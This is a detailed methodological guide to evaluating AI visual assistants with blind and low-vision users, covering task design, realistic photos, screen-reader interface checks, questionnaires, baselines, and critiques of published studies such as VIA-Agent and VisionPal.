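The best source of tasks is what blind people already ask for. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 106 people with visual impairments and built its tests around the uses they said they were likely to adopt. The tests included assistive equipment, which general tests of image models tend to leave out. When asked to name a liquid level indicator, which warns when a cup is nearly full, one model answered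 "measuring cup". The tests also included unanswerable questions. When asked what was written on a parcel, in a video that did not show enough to tell, a model answered "Amazon". Without such questions, an assistant that always guesses will look as good as one that abstains when it should.

Garg and colleagues asked 86 blind and low-vision adults which tasks they would mostly give to AI and which to a person. Most chose AI for reading a food label (69%), identifying toiletries (67%) and identifying an unknown item at home (64%). For reading medicine labels, 45% chose AI, although several AI tools warn against that use. For finding a particular product in a shop, 55% preferred a person, so a study built around supermarket shopping would test a task for which most of these participants would not choose AI.

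Tasks should also differ in how serious a mistake would be, how hard the scene is to describe, and whether the user can check the answer by touch. The set of tasks below is illustrative and does not come from a published source.

| Task | Cost of a mistake | Visual complexity | Can touch check the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which of two shirts is blue | Low | Low | No |
| Say which way a mug's handle points | Low | Low | Yes |
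| Find the scissors on a crowded desk | Low | High | Yes |
| Tell a tin of pears from a tin of peaches | High for someone with an allergy | Low | No |
| Read the dose on a box of tablets | High | Medium (small print) | No |
| Find the amount due on a bill | Medium, and private | High | No |

The last column is easy to neglect. If most tasks resemble the mug, participants will catch most mistakes by touch, and the assistant will seem safer than it would be with tins and tablets.

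### Trying out the assistant and recording the right answers

The researchers should then run every task themselves several times. A language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so one success proves little. If an assistant gets a task right 80% of the time, three trial runs will all succeed about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Trial runs also show which tasks every system passes or every system fails. Dropping those tasks makes a comparison between two systems more sensitive, but the remaining tasks no longer give a fair estimate of either system's overall accuracy.

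A team that uses a model through its developer interface can often keep the same version throughout a study. Garg and colleagues used a dated release of GPT-4.1, but Google offered no version name more specific than "gemini-2.5-flash". They also reported the prompt, the limit on answer length and the settings that control how much the wording varies. Consumer apps rarely allow this much control. A team testing one can record the app version and date at each session, save every answer, hold the sessions close together, and repeat a few fixed tasks at the beginning and end to detect changes in the assistant. It should also switch off any memory feature, because the assistant may otherwise carry an answer from one participant's session into the next.

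Recording ground truth takes longer than most teams expect. For each photo, Garg and colleagues recorded the product, brand and variety, such as kidney beans, Great Value, light red. A second researcher checked every entry, and the team dropped photos they could not agree on. This took four researchers more than three months, partly because they had only the photos to work from. In a live study, someone can read the label on the product itself, but they should also record what the photo shows. If the dose on a medicine box is outside the frame, the assistant should abstain, and an answer of "one tablet" is a lucky guess even if it matches the box.

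### Why the photos must come from blind photographers

Sighted researchers tend to photograph a tin squarely, in focus and the right way up, but a survey by Garg and colleagues shows how different ordinary use is. They ran it in March 2025 through the mailing lists of two US blindness organisations and their own contacts. All 86 respondents used a screen reader and regularly used AI to describe images. To identify products, 77% used Be My AI and 70% used Seeing AI. Of those who answered the question, two-thirds said taking a good photo was the hardest part. Most (63%) needed two or three photos, and nearly half spent two to four minutes getting the information they wanted.

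When an app rejected a photo, only six of the 86 respondents were very or extremely confident that they knew why. One wrote that many users have been blind since birth and that "how to deal with photos completely escapes us". The most common complaint about the descriptions was a missing detail, such as the name of a lipstick colour. More dangerously, one respondent's app described tinned pears as peaches, to which her husband was severely allergic, and another's gave medicine names that were not on the packet. The respondents were established users, so the survey probably understates the difficulty for beginners.

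The researchers took 1,859 photos of single packaged products from VizWiz, a public collection of pictures taken by blind people. Of these, 729 were clean and 1,130 had faults such as blur, bad framing (part of the product was outside the picture) or rotation of more than 45 degrees. Four models described every photo, and researchers marked all 7,436 descriptions by hand without knowing which model had written them. They counted a description as correct only if it gave the product, brand and variety without a serious fabrication.

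| Fault in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
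| All faulty photos | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

If half of a user's photos had a fault, GPT-4.1 would on these figures get about 13% of all the photos wrong, roughly nine times the 1.5% in a study that used only clean pictures. The errors also sound plausible. Gemini described a blurred tin of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup. Three models identified a partly visible pack of Sprite Zero as Pepsi, and GPT-4.1 identified it as Dr Pepper.

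The faults affected the models differently. Rotation did the least damage to GPT-4.1 and the most to Molmo, so a test with only one kind of fault could rank models wrongly. Garg and colleagues also report the results as odds (the number of right answers for each wrong one), which are easy to misread. GPT-4.1 gave 718 right answers and 11 wrong ones on clean photos, or about 65 to one. With blur alone, it gave 112 right and 31 wrong, or less than four to one. Its odds fell by 94%, while its accuracy fell by 20 percentage points. Across the four models, the researchers estimated that the odds fell by 88% for blur, 84% for bad framing and 79% for rotation.

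Real photos are probably harder than this selection. The researchers left out any picture that three or more of five sighted workers had found unrecognisable, and could not score expiry dates or ingredients. They cite an earlier study by Davis, Xie and Gurari that found only 46% of 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packaging legible. But the marking was strict, and a description of a box of sweets that omitted "chewy" counted as wrong.

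Companies have replaced these models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how an app on sale in late 2026 would perform. A team can run a current model on the annotated photos, which are available, but should also add new ones because models may have learned from the public set. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that the two models with the best scores on VizWiz questions in English, PaliGemma (76%) and MiniCPM-V-2.6 (72%), had both trained on VizWiz material. Their scores fell to 17% and 31% when the questions were translated into other languages. Weak language skills may explain part of the fall, but the English scores did not predict performance on unfamiliar material.

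It is better to have blind participants photograph the actual tins and boxes with their own phones than to blur clean pictures with software, since more than half of the faulty photos had several faults at once. It is also better to keep every shot, including those the app rejected. Researchers can then give the same photos to each system they want to compare.

### Checking the interface before the study

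Even if an assistant's answer is perfect, the participant may never hear it. *A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users* (Leporini, Buzzi and Della Penna, 2025) tested for this problem in ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Three blind experts, one of them a member of the research team, used the JAWS screen reader, and two sighted experts examined the pages' code. Each person worked alone on three tasks: writing a prompt; reading the answer and asking a follow-up question; and copying an answer into another document.

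All four pages opened with the keyboard focus in the text box. None had a shortcut for returning to it, so users had to know a screen-reader command. In ChatGPT, the upload button appeared twice, once without a label. The pages differed more after the user had sent the question.

| Tool (2025) | While the user waits | When the answer arrives | Moving between answers | Copying an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
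| ChatGPT | Announces that it is generating a response | Screen reader reads it automatically | Headings, but uninformative ones | Button does not indicate which answer it copies |
| Copilot | Silence | Screen reader reads it automatically | Headings, but uninformative ones | Button does not indicate which answer it copies |
| Gemini | "Gemini is typing" | "Gemini has responded", then the user must find the text | Headings that contain the question | Button hidden in a "More options" menu |
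| Perplexity | "Pending", but only sometimes | User must find the text | No headings | Button does not indicate which answer it copies |

If a study had timed people using Gemini and ChatGPT that year, the seconds Gemini's users spent looking for the text would have counted against its model. There were only a few testers, and they had more than 20 years' experience with screen readers, so novices would probably have lost more time.

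An automatic checker is not enough. Lighthouse, a program that scores web pages, gave all four pages more than 90% for accessibility. Checkers also give conflicting results. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* lists an early comparison in which Google's Bard passed one checker but had 26 faults on a second, while ChatGPT failed the first but had no faults of that type on the second.

Newer tests come from individual users and developers. In March 2026 the developer wiscer tested Claude's website with the NVDA screen reader and Chrome. *Screen Reader Experience Analysis on claude.ai* (wiscer, 2026) sorts the problems into blockers (the task is impossible), barriers (it takes much more effort) and friction (it works, but is tiresome). The one blocker was a list of keyboard shortcuts that the screen reader could not read. One barrier was that the page did not announce when an answer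 was complete. The developer makes a browser extension that addresses these problems, so has a reason to stress them. A blind NVDA user who commented on the post described a different fault, in which the screen reader kept repeating partial text as it arrived. In May the podcast That Real Blind Tech Show (2026) compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with VoiceOver on the Mac and gave ChatGPT a D minus for usability.

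Interfaces can also become less accessible suddenly. In July, Darren12 (2026) reported in *Serious accessibility regressions in ChatGPT with VoiceOver and NVDA* that pressing Enter on "Deep Research" often turned on the microphone instead. Some forum users got round this by simulating a mouse click, but another tried similar suggestions without success. In a study that week, participants' scores would have depended on whether they knew the workaround. A blind tester should therefore repeat the interface check a day or two before the first session, with each screen reader that participants will use.

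Researchers who build their own chat page can avoid much of this trouble. For *Touching or Chatting* (2026), a study of charts, the team revised its page with a blind co-author. The page announces that the AI is thinking, reads each answer aloud as it arrives, and marks every turn with a heading and a spoken label for the speaker.

During sessions, the observer should record interface failures separately from model failures. Being unable to find the "Send" button is an interface failure. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), ChatGPT told a user who had said they were blind to "click the green button", which is a model failure however accessible the page is. Participants will not always make this distinction. In *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design*, Hosamane, Walters and colleagues (2025) watched nine people use Facebook's reporting tools. When a panel opened, VoiceOver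 did not move to it. All eight participants who relied on VoiceOver got lost there at least once, and several blamed themselves.

### Running the session

Participants should bring their own phone or computer, with their own screen reader and settings. Hosamane and colleagues did this with 15 participants and let them choose the place, such as home, a library or a quiet café. Familiar settings matter partly because an unfamiliar voice at the default speed would slow an experienced user down. *Expanding a Large Inclusive Study* tested how well 1,409 volunteers understood fast synthetic speech and found that visually impaired people could generally follow higher rates than sighted people. The researcher may be unable to follow speech at the participant's speed, so the session needs a recording to replay more slowly.

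Test sessions need a generous schedule. In *Comparing Concurrent and Retrospective Verbal Protocols for Blind and Sighted Users*, blind participants took about three times as long as sighted ones on website tasks. In Hosamane and colleagues' study, sessions with six tasks on Facebook or X, breaks and a closing discussion lasted a median of two and a quarter hours.

Thinking aloud makes it harder to listen to a screen reader. One participant in the comparison of the two methods said "when I think aloud I may miss what JAWS is talking to me". Thinking aloud is harder still when the assistant also speaks. An assistant with an open microphone may also mistake the participant's remarks or the screen reader's speech for a question.

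With retrospective commentary, participants work in silence, then listen to a recording of their session, pausing it with the space bar to explain what they were doing. In the comparison, this method revealed 76% of the distinct problems found, while thinking aloud revealed 51%. Only 27% of the problems came up with both methods. The blind participants were evenly split on which method they preferred. The study tested websites, but the case for working in silence should be stronger with a talking assistant, particularly when researchers are also measuring time. A compromise is to ask short questions after each task. Hosamane and colleagues combined this with thinking aloud, and broke long silences with prompts such as "What is VoiceOver saying now?"

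For voice assistants, participants also need a mute control that they can find by touch. An on-screen button is a poor choice because the screen reader may speak its name into the open microphone. A sliding switch on a headset cable works better than a push button with a small light, because users can feel from the switch's position whether the microphone is on. The team should also decide whether participants will tell the assistant that they are blind, as several did in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025), because this can change its answers.

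Consent materials need to be as accessible as the tasks. The *Accessibility check list* for research with visually impaired people recommends recording each person's access needs at first contact and offering study information in several formats. This means sending the consent form days ahead as a plain document, large print, braille or audio, and reading it aloud on request. Some online forms ask people to draw their signature with a mouse, which a screen-reader user may be unable to do without help. A recorded "yes" or a typed name can replace the signature if the ethics board allows it.

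A blind co-researcher should lead the pilot and have the authority to change the procedure. Hosamane and colleagues, who are all sighted, acknowledge that they may not immediately notice problems their participants meet every day. The pilot should cover every step from the first email to the payment, because an inaccessible gift card is also a failure of the study. Two or three sessions will reveal most of the serious obstacles. If the procedure changes afterwards, the final data should exclude the pilot results.

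### Giving the System Usability Scale and NASA-TLX without sight

The System Usability Scale, which John Brooke developed in 1986, measures how easy people think a system is to use. It has ten statements, and people respond to each on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable ("I thought the system was easy to use") and the even-numbered ones unfavourable ("I found the system unnecessarily complex"). The score is

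2.5 × [sum of (response − 1) for odd items + sum of (5 − response) for even items],

which gives a number from 0 to 100. It is not a percentage. Someone who answers 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one scores 2.5 × (15 + 15) = 75.

Several statements in the System Usability Scale fit blind users badly, although none mentions seeing. *Building the Accessible Usability Scale*, from Fable, a company that sells testing by disabled people, presents a version for people who use assistive technology. The original has a statement about needing help from "a technical person", but a blind user may only need someone who can see, and Fable's version uses "another person". Fable also limits the statement about how quickly "most people" would learn the system to people with the same assistive technology. It replaces the statement that functions were "well integrated" with one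 about whether they made sense and were compatible with the user's technology.

These changes can change the score. Suppose a man finds an app simple but needs his neighbour to aim the camera. He disagrees (2) with the original statement that he would need a technical person, which adds 7.5 points to his score. He agrees (4) with the reworded statement that he would need another person, which adds only 2.5. Rewording this one item lowers his score by five points, so a team should not compare scores from the two versions. If it needs to compare its results with older studies, it can present the original ten statements first and add the reworded ones as separate questions. Fable's *Accessible Usability Scale (AUS)* page gives average scores of 55 for desktop screen readers and 65 across 2,100 sessions with users of assistive technology in general. Those averages come from products that Fable's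 customers chose to test, so they are only a rough guide to what is normal.

The second questionnaire, NASA-TLX, measures workload through six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, people also answer 15 questions comparing the six in pairs to show which mattered most, and the score is a weighted average. Those extra questions are a lot to hear aloud. Many researchers leave out the weights and use the plain average, known as the raw score. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) cites several studies in which the two versions agreed closely.

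The performance item, "How successful were you in accomplishing what you were asked to do?", relies on sight more than any other item in either questionnaire. Someone who read the wrong dose and has no reason to doubt it will truthfully answer "perfect", which lowers their workload score. Researchers should report this item separately, beside the task result, to show how often people believed they had succeeded when they had not.

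The direction of the scale also causes confusion. On the NASA (1986) form, the mental, physical and time items run from "very low" to "very high", but performance runs from "perfect" to "failure", so a high number is bad. A sighted person can see the labels at each end of the line, but a screen-reader user may hear only 20 numbers. An online form should present each question separately, not in a grid, and explain both ends of the scale in the question text. A researcher reading the questions aloud can say "1 means perfect and 20 means failure" and then check the reply by asking, "You said 18, so it went badly?" The same check helps with the unfavourable statements on the usability scale, where listeners easily lose track of what agreeing means.

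People may rate the assistant more favourably when they answer aloud, so the person asking should not be the one who built it. The questions must also be clear about what is being rated, because "the system" could mean the model, the app, the phone or the screen reader. For workload, it helps to ask separately about taking the photo and using the answer. If taking the photo was tiring, a combined rating can hide how easy the conversation was.

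### Walking, medicines and private images

Any task that involves walking needs someone whose only job is safety, ideally an orientation and mobility (O&M) instructor. That person checks the route on the day, agrees on a stop word with the participant, and stays within reach. Participants keep their cane or guide dog. The team should decide in advance that the safety person will step in before a collision, and should count each intervention as a failure of the assistance, even if nobody was hurt. Loud instructions can mask traffic noise, so participants should have both ears uncovered during outdoor tests.

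For medicine tasks, the team can use empty boxes or packets with invented names, because nobody should act on an answer about a drug they take. If a participant photographs their own tablets in a diary study, a sighted person needs to check the answer the same day and correct any dangerous mistake, even if that affects the data. If researchers have planted errors, they must explain them before the participant leaves.

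Photos can show things their owner doesn't know are there, such as a letter on the table or a child in the background. Garg and colleagues found that 56% of respondents would mostly use AI when personal privacy mattered most, while 47% would mostly turn to a person when data security mattered most. One respondent called the choice "a catch-22", since a company may store the picture and a person may copy down what is in it. The consent form should state which company receives the images, how long it keeps them, whether it trains models on them, and who on the research team will look at them. Participants should be able to delete any picture without giving a reason, and to have someone they trust describe it to them first.

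Props avoid much of the risk of using participants' own documents and accounts. For a reading task, a bank statement with an invented name and balance works as well as a real one. Hosamane and colleagues used dummy accounts on X and replaced abusive posts with placeholders, so that nobody had to expose their own account or read real insults. Tests of computer-use agents also need accounts that hold no real money and cannot send messages to strangers.

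### Checklist

This list combines practices from the studies above with practical additions; nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Collect real requests from blind users and choose tasks that differ in stakes, visual complexity and whether touch can check the answer. Include some that the assistant cannot answer.
2. Have blind people photograph the test objects with their own phones, and keep the bad shots.
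3. Write down the correct answer from the object itself, then note whether each photo shows it. Have a second person check both.
4. Run every task several times. Record the model, app version, date, prompt and settings, and turn off memory.
5. Ask a blind tester to complete the tasks with each screen reader in the study, and again a day or two before the first session.
6. Prepare separate codes for failures of the model, the interface, the photo and the task instructions.
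7. Send consent forms in the format each person asked for, and accept consent without a drawn signature.
8. Run a full pilot under a blind co-researcher, including the questionnaires and the payment.
9. At each session, note the device, screen reader, version and speech rate. Test the recording and let the participant find the mute switch by touch.
10. Choose between thinking aloud and commentary afterwards, and use the same method for every system.
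11. Read out both ends of every rating scale, and report self-rated success beside actual success.
12. Name the person who can stop a walking task, replace real medicines and documents with props, and set a date for deleting the images.

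## Measuring whether the assistant is useful

An assistant can describe a scene accurately without giving the user what they wanted. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app called VisionPal for two weeks. One of them photographed the bulletin board in her office break room to find out what was on it. The app correctly identified flyers, notices and a map, but could not read them from that distance, while her sighted colleagues could read them at a glance. Researchers who scored only the description would count this as a success, so they also need to measure whether people got what they needed and how much effort it took.

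### What to record for each task

For a set task, researchers decide beforehand what counts as finished. If the task is to find out how to cook a frozen lasagne, full success means the participant ends up with the right oven temperature and cooking time. If the assistant gives the right temperature but leaves out the time, the participant has a partial success and knows to ask again. If it gives the right temperature but the wrong time, the participant has no reason to ask again and may eat undercooked food. Awarding half a point in both cases would hide the more serious failure, so researchers need to code omissions and false statements separately.

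In daily life nobody sets the task, so participants have to state their own goal. It is best to ask for the goal before the assistant answers, because the answer can change what people say they were looking for. Afterwards, researchers can ask whether the participant got the information they wanted and check the answer against the photo. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues asked people what information they had wanted, but not whether they got it. The goal was unknown in 141 of the 551 diary entries because the participant had not stated it.

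Timing should start when the participant begins the task and stop when they say they have finished, so that it includes retaken photos and any checking. Stopping at the first correct answer would miss the time the participant spends confirming it.

A turn is one request and the reply to it. Fewer turns usually mean less work for the user. One VisionPal user, who had to extract details one at a time, wrote, "It just feels like pulling teeth to get all of the information!" But a sculptor in the same study held 46 conversations, more than anyone else, because he wanted more detail, often about how his clay pieces would look to a sighted person. Turn counts are informative when a task has a definite end, but they are of little use for evaluating exploration.

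Researchers should also count each time a sighted person helps, and note what the help was for. If 16 of 20 people finish a task but six of them needed someone to find a button or aim the camera, the results should report both the 16 who finished and the ten who finished independently. Someone who lives alone may not find the assistant useful if they need help aiming the camera, though someone who is happy to ask a neighbour still may.

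Ratings cover what an observer cannot see. Workload questionnaires measure how hard the task felt, and satisfaction questions measure whether the experience met people's expectations. It is also useful to ask how confident people are that they finished the task. *Task Mode* (2025), which tested a tool that filters web pages to suit the user's task, timed each task and then collected all three ratings, along with how easy the information was to find. Confidence, like self-rated success on the NASA questionnaire, should be reported alongside the actual result.

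### Choosing a baseline

A success rate means little unless readers know how well people would have managed without the assistant. For example, users might find the time of the next bus on 70% of attempts with a new assistant, 40% with an older app, 65% with a screen reader on the bus company's website, and 95% with a sighted volunteer on a video call. The makers could truthfully report a gain of 30 percentage points over the older app, a gain of five over the screen reader, or a loss of 25 compared with the volunteer.

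An older app is a suitable baseline for someone deciding whether to upgrade, but it is also the easiest to beat, particularly if the researchers choose a version that its makers have since replaced. A human helper is a harder baseline, and helpers differ. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues describe an experiment by Bujacz and colleagues, who compared walking alone, walking with a guide present, and walking with directions from a remote sighted assistant. People made fewer errors and moved faster with the guide beside them, but they had a better sense of their surroundings with the remote assistant. Measuring only speed and errors would have missed that advantage.

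Without an assistant, users sometimes have to do without the information or get it in a less convenient way. One VisionPal participant, a Paralympic athlete, used the app to check on her guide dog while she ran on a treadmill. Otherwise she could have reached down to touch the dog or asked someone in the gym. Researchers can learn about such alternatives by asking after each use, "What would you have done without the app?"

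For work on a computer, the natural baseline is the participant's own screen reader. *Conversational AI for Digital Accessibility* (Esposito, Lanzilotti and colleagues, 2026, *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction*) compared this baseline with a system that lets people browse a website by talking to it, in an experiment with 30 blind and low-vision people. Participants were more successful at tasks and had a better experience with the conversational system, according to a summary in *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026).

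The system grew out of an Italian project, whose members described their planned comparison in 2024. *Participatory Design for Creating Conversational Agents to Improve Web Accessibility*, by Costabile, Lanzilotti and colleagues, presents a prototype called ConWeb, which reads a page's code and arranges the contents as a tree that users can explore by voice. Each participant was to use both ConWeb and a screen reader such as JAWS or NVDA, in random order, on the website of the city of Bari. The four tasks included finding out how to request an identity card and how to pay the waste tax.

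If the final experiment followed this plan, its tasks may suit ConWeb better than a random selection from the website would, because the researchers based them on the browsing patterns they had built ConWeb to support. Participants would also have done the same four tasks with both systems, so they could have remembered where to find the waste tax the second time. One of the two questionnaires, SASSI, was designed for speech interfaces. It includes a question about whether users knew what to say to the system, which makes sense for ConWeb but hardly applies to a screen reader operated from the keyboard.

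The plan may also have put ConWeb at a disadvantage. Participants saw two demonstrations of it before they started, whereas regular screen-reader users may have years of practice with their screen readers. If ConWeb still did better, longer practice might widen its lead. Researchers could test this by repeating the comparison after participants had used ConWeb at home for a month.

The choice of website affects the result too. A screen reader works well on a carefully built page and badly on one with unlabelled buttons, so a poor website can make any alternative look good. But poor websites also hamper AI. A11y explained reports that AudioEye, a company that sells accessibility services, tested agents on six websites and found that fixing the accessibility problems on the worst of them raised task completion from 31% to 96%. A fair test would include both good and bad pages and report the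 results for each separately.

Matera (2026), a co-author of the experiment, also presented results from the project in an April talk. Participants found conversational browsing easier and less mentally demanding than a screen reader, and most finished their tasks without outside help. The slides list 50 participants, which may include people from a separate test of form-filling with the city of Milan. The finding about outside help is valuable because a general success rate doesn't show whether people needed help. The same count for the screen reader would make it more valuable, since people who had used one for years may have needed no help either.

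### VIA-Agent

In *Sighted by Default*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three phone apps on tasks with a definite end. Their own app, VIA-Agent, streams live video to a model instructed to restate the user's goal before each reply, keep the reply short and admit uncertainty. Doubao, a general assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance, also works from live video. With Be My AI, the user takes a photo and waits for a description.

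Nine participants each did nine tasks with every app. One participant was totally blind, four had light perception and four had low vision. Six tasks involved walking to a destination indoors, outdoors or both, on a simple or a cluttered route. The other three involved finding and picking up an item placed high, at eye level or low. This gave 81 trials for each app, or 243 in all. The success counts in the table come from the percentages that Zhao and colleagues report for each task.

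| Measure | VIA-Agent | Doubao | Be My AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful walks (of 54) | 47 | 41 | 0 |
| Items found (of 27) | 25 | 24 | 13 |
| Mean time per task | 91.7 s | 116.7 s | About 211 s |
| Mean turns per task | 4.3 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Typical (median) wait for a reply | 2.8 s | 2.3 s | 7.4 s |
| System Usability Scale (0 to 100) | 83.5 | 78.4 | 32.4 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 |

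VIA-Agent succeeded in 89% of trials and Doubao in 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, meaning that both apps did so well that there was little room to improve. That explanation is plausible for the simple outdoor walk, which everyone completed with both apps, but it does not fit the hardest walk, a cluttered indoor and outdoor route where five people succeeded with VIA-Agent and four with Doubao.

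The small sample is a better explanation. The researchers tested each task separately, with a method that counts only people who succeeded with one app and failed with the other. For a difference to be statistically significant, at least six of the nine participants would have to succeed only with VIA-Agent, and none only with Doubao. The results are therefore compatible with equal success, or with a real advantage of nine points that the study was too small to detect.

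The evidence on time is stronger. VIA-Agent was faster than Doubao on all nine tasks, and each difference was significant. But the time limits make the averages harder to interpret. A walk that reached 240 seconds, or a search that reached 180, counted as a failure and was included in the average at that limit. Every walk with Be My AI reached the limit, so its mean time on each walking task was 240 seconds, and we don't know how long those walks would have taken without the limit.

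The limits also mix success with speed. On the hardest walk, the mean was 191 seconds with VIA-Agent and 216 with Doubao. These averages include four failures at 240 seconds for VIA-Agent and five for Doubao. Removing them gives

(9 × 191.1 − 4 × 240) / 5 = 152 seconds for VIA-Agent, and

(9 × 216.2 − 5 × 240) / 4 = 187 seconds for Doubao.

Over all nine tasks, the same calculation gives about 74 and 89 seconds for successful trials. VIA-Agent still looks faster, but by about 17% instead of the published 21%. Both figures are valid, but the published one includes time lost on failed attempts, while the other covers only successful attempts and compares slightly different sets of trials. A paper should report both. Researchers can also use survival analysis, a statistical method that treats a walk cut off at 240 seconds as one that would have taken at least that long.

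The number of turns and the wait for a reply are both poor guides to usefulness. Be My AI needed the fewest turns of the three assistants, but nobody reached a destination with it. Its users ran out of time while taking photos and waiting for replies. VIA-Agent typically took half a second longer to reply than Doubao, but people finished sooner with it because they needed fewer replies.

Participants reported a lower workload with VIA-Agent than with Be My AI on all six scales of the NASA questionnaire. Workload did not differ significantly between VIA-Agent and Doubao, so saving 25 seconds per task did not make the work feel measurably easier, at least with nine people. Participants trusted VIA-Agent significantly more than either of the other assistants. Some of this trust was deserved, since VIA-Agent identified objects correctly in 94% of the relevant replies, compared with 89% for Doubao.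 Its confident statements were right 96% of the time and its hedged ones 81%.

VIA-Agent appears to let people reach destinations they would never reach with Be My AI, but it appears only moderately faster than Doubao. The comparison with Be My AI mostly shows that live video suits walking better than single photos do, so it is weak evidence about tasks such as reading a label at home. No participant did the tasks without an app, so the study cannot show how much of the success is due to the apps. Some of the people with low vision or a cane might have completed the simple outdoor walk by themselves.

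Participants used the apps in three orders set by a 3 × 3 Latin square, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. Each app comes first, second and third equally often, so practice and tiredness affect them all equally. However, B comes directly after A twice, and C never does. If A is frustrating, B benefits from the contrast in two of the orders, while C never benefits. Using all six possible orders removes this problem, but it requires a multiple of six participants so that equal numbers get each order.

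Tiredness was a concern in this study. The average task times add up to about 63 minutes per person, half of that with Be My AI. Sessions lasted about two hours, including training, three rounds of questionnaires and an interview. Spreading the apps over three days would have reduced tiredness, but might have made it harder for people to compare them in the interview.

### When developers test their own system

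Zhao and colleagues built VIA-Agent, chose the tasks, drew the reference routes and ran the sessions. This is normal in the field, because usually only the people who build a prototype have the time and equipment to test it. The arrangement can favour the new system even when the researchers are honest.

Much of VIA-Agent's advantage could come from preparation. The team had refined it over repeated trials with two blind or low-vision people on walking and object-finding tasks, using task time, turns and success to find its faults. They then judged all three apps on the same kinds of task with the same measures. Doubao's makers had no such chance to prepare. Refining an app this way is legitimate, but the result shows only how a tuned app compares with a general one on the tasks it was tuned for. Tasks chosen by an outside group, such as cooking or sorting post, would show whether the advantage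 carries over.

The questionnaire ratings are the most prone to bias. Participants could easily tell the apps apart, and they gave their ratings aloud to a researcher, which can make people more generous. The timings are less prone to bias because the system logged them automatically, although an experimenter had to confirm when the task was complete. Readers can therefore put more weight on the timing result of 25 seconds than on the trust score of 6.2.

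Zhao and colleagues also tested which parts of VIA-Agent mattered by removing them one at a time on the cluttered indoor walk. Without the instructions to be brief, replies grew from 29 words to 47, and the mean time rose from 96 to 132 seconds. Without the instructions to admit uncertainty, the time was 127 seconds and trust fell from 6.2 to 4.7. These results are useful because the same team built every version. But the figures for the complete app match those in the main comparison to the last decimal, which suggests the researchers reused them. If people tried the reduced versions on another day, practice, tiredness or a busier corridor could also have affected the times.

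A few inexpensive changes would make such a study more convincing. Someone from outside the team can run the sessions. The researchers can present all the systems under neutral names such as A, B and C, with the same voice and phone interface, so participants don't know which one the team built. They can also register the main measure and the time limits before the first session, so they can't choose the most favorable measure afterward. Publishing the conversations would let others check the coding.

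### VisionPal and daily use

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues studied what happened when people used an assistant for problems they chose themselves, rather than tasks set by researchers. The 20 participants were 19 to 75 years old; 13 were blind and 7 had low vision. All had used Seeing AI or Be My AI before, so the study leaves out beginners. Each person used VisionPal for two weeks between October and December 2024 and received 100 dollars.

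VisionPal ran on a dated version of GPT-4o. The user took a photo, heard a one-sentence description and could then ask questions about it. The researchers kept the description short to encourage questions. Users asked at least one question in 375 of the 551 entries (68%), but this figure partly reflects the design. An app that began with a full paragraph would probably get fewer questions without being any more or less useful.

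After each use, a short survey asked:

1. How satisfied were you with the information? (1 to 5)
2. How much do you trust it? (1 to 5)
3. Where were you?
4. What information did you want?
5. Did you have any problems?
6. Is there anything else you want to add?

The app sent daily reminders. The researchers also told participants not to base critical decisions on the AI alone. This precaution was sensible, but it may have led people to ask fewer serious questions or check more answers than they otherwise would.

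Satisfaction averaged 4.13 out of 5. Half of the ratings were fives and only 7% were ones or twos. Trust averaged 3.76, with 6% of ratings in the lowest two categories. These averages come from 446 entries, because participants did not submit the survey for the other 105. One person left it unfinished in 33 of 62 entries. Average satisfaction would have been above the midpoint of the scale whatever the missing ratings were, ranging from 3.54 if they were all ones to 4.30 if they were all fives.

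The averages also give more weight to people who used the app often. One participant completed 45 surveys, more than the five least active participants put together. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues adjusted for this when they calculated how common each goal and location was. Averaging each person's ratings first, and then averaging the 20 results, would adjust for it in the satisfaction scores too.

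The researchers judged accuracy themselves by comparing the descriptions and answers with the photos. They gave a description three points if it contained no hallucinations, two points if it contained one, and one point if it contained more. The average was 2.91 out of 3, even though 45 of the 550 scored descriptions (8%) contained at least one false statement. The scale also ignores omissions, so the description of the bulletin board could earn full marks without mentioning what the notices said. A one-sentence description is more likely to score well because it makes few claims that could be wrong.

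The researchers first decided whether each photo contained enough evidence to answer the user's question. A clear picture of a cat was enough to answer "Is the cat asleep or awake?" but not "What emotion is this cat feeling right now?" Of the 626 questions, 549 were answerable, and the researchers gave each answer to those questions one of seven codes.

| Code | Meaning | Answers | Share of 549 answerable questions | Share of 468 answered questions |
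|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Complete and free of errors | 311 | 56.6% | 66.5% |
| Partially correct | Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| Partially incorrect | Some true and some false content | 43 | 7.8% | 9.2% |
| Incorrect | Only false content | 79 | 14.4% | 16.9% |
| Abstained | App said it could not give the information | 59 | 10.7% | – |
| Ignored | Reply did not address the question | 4 | 0.7% | – |
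| No response | Technical failure | 18 | 3.3% | – |

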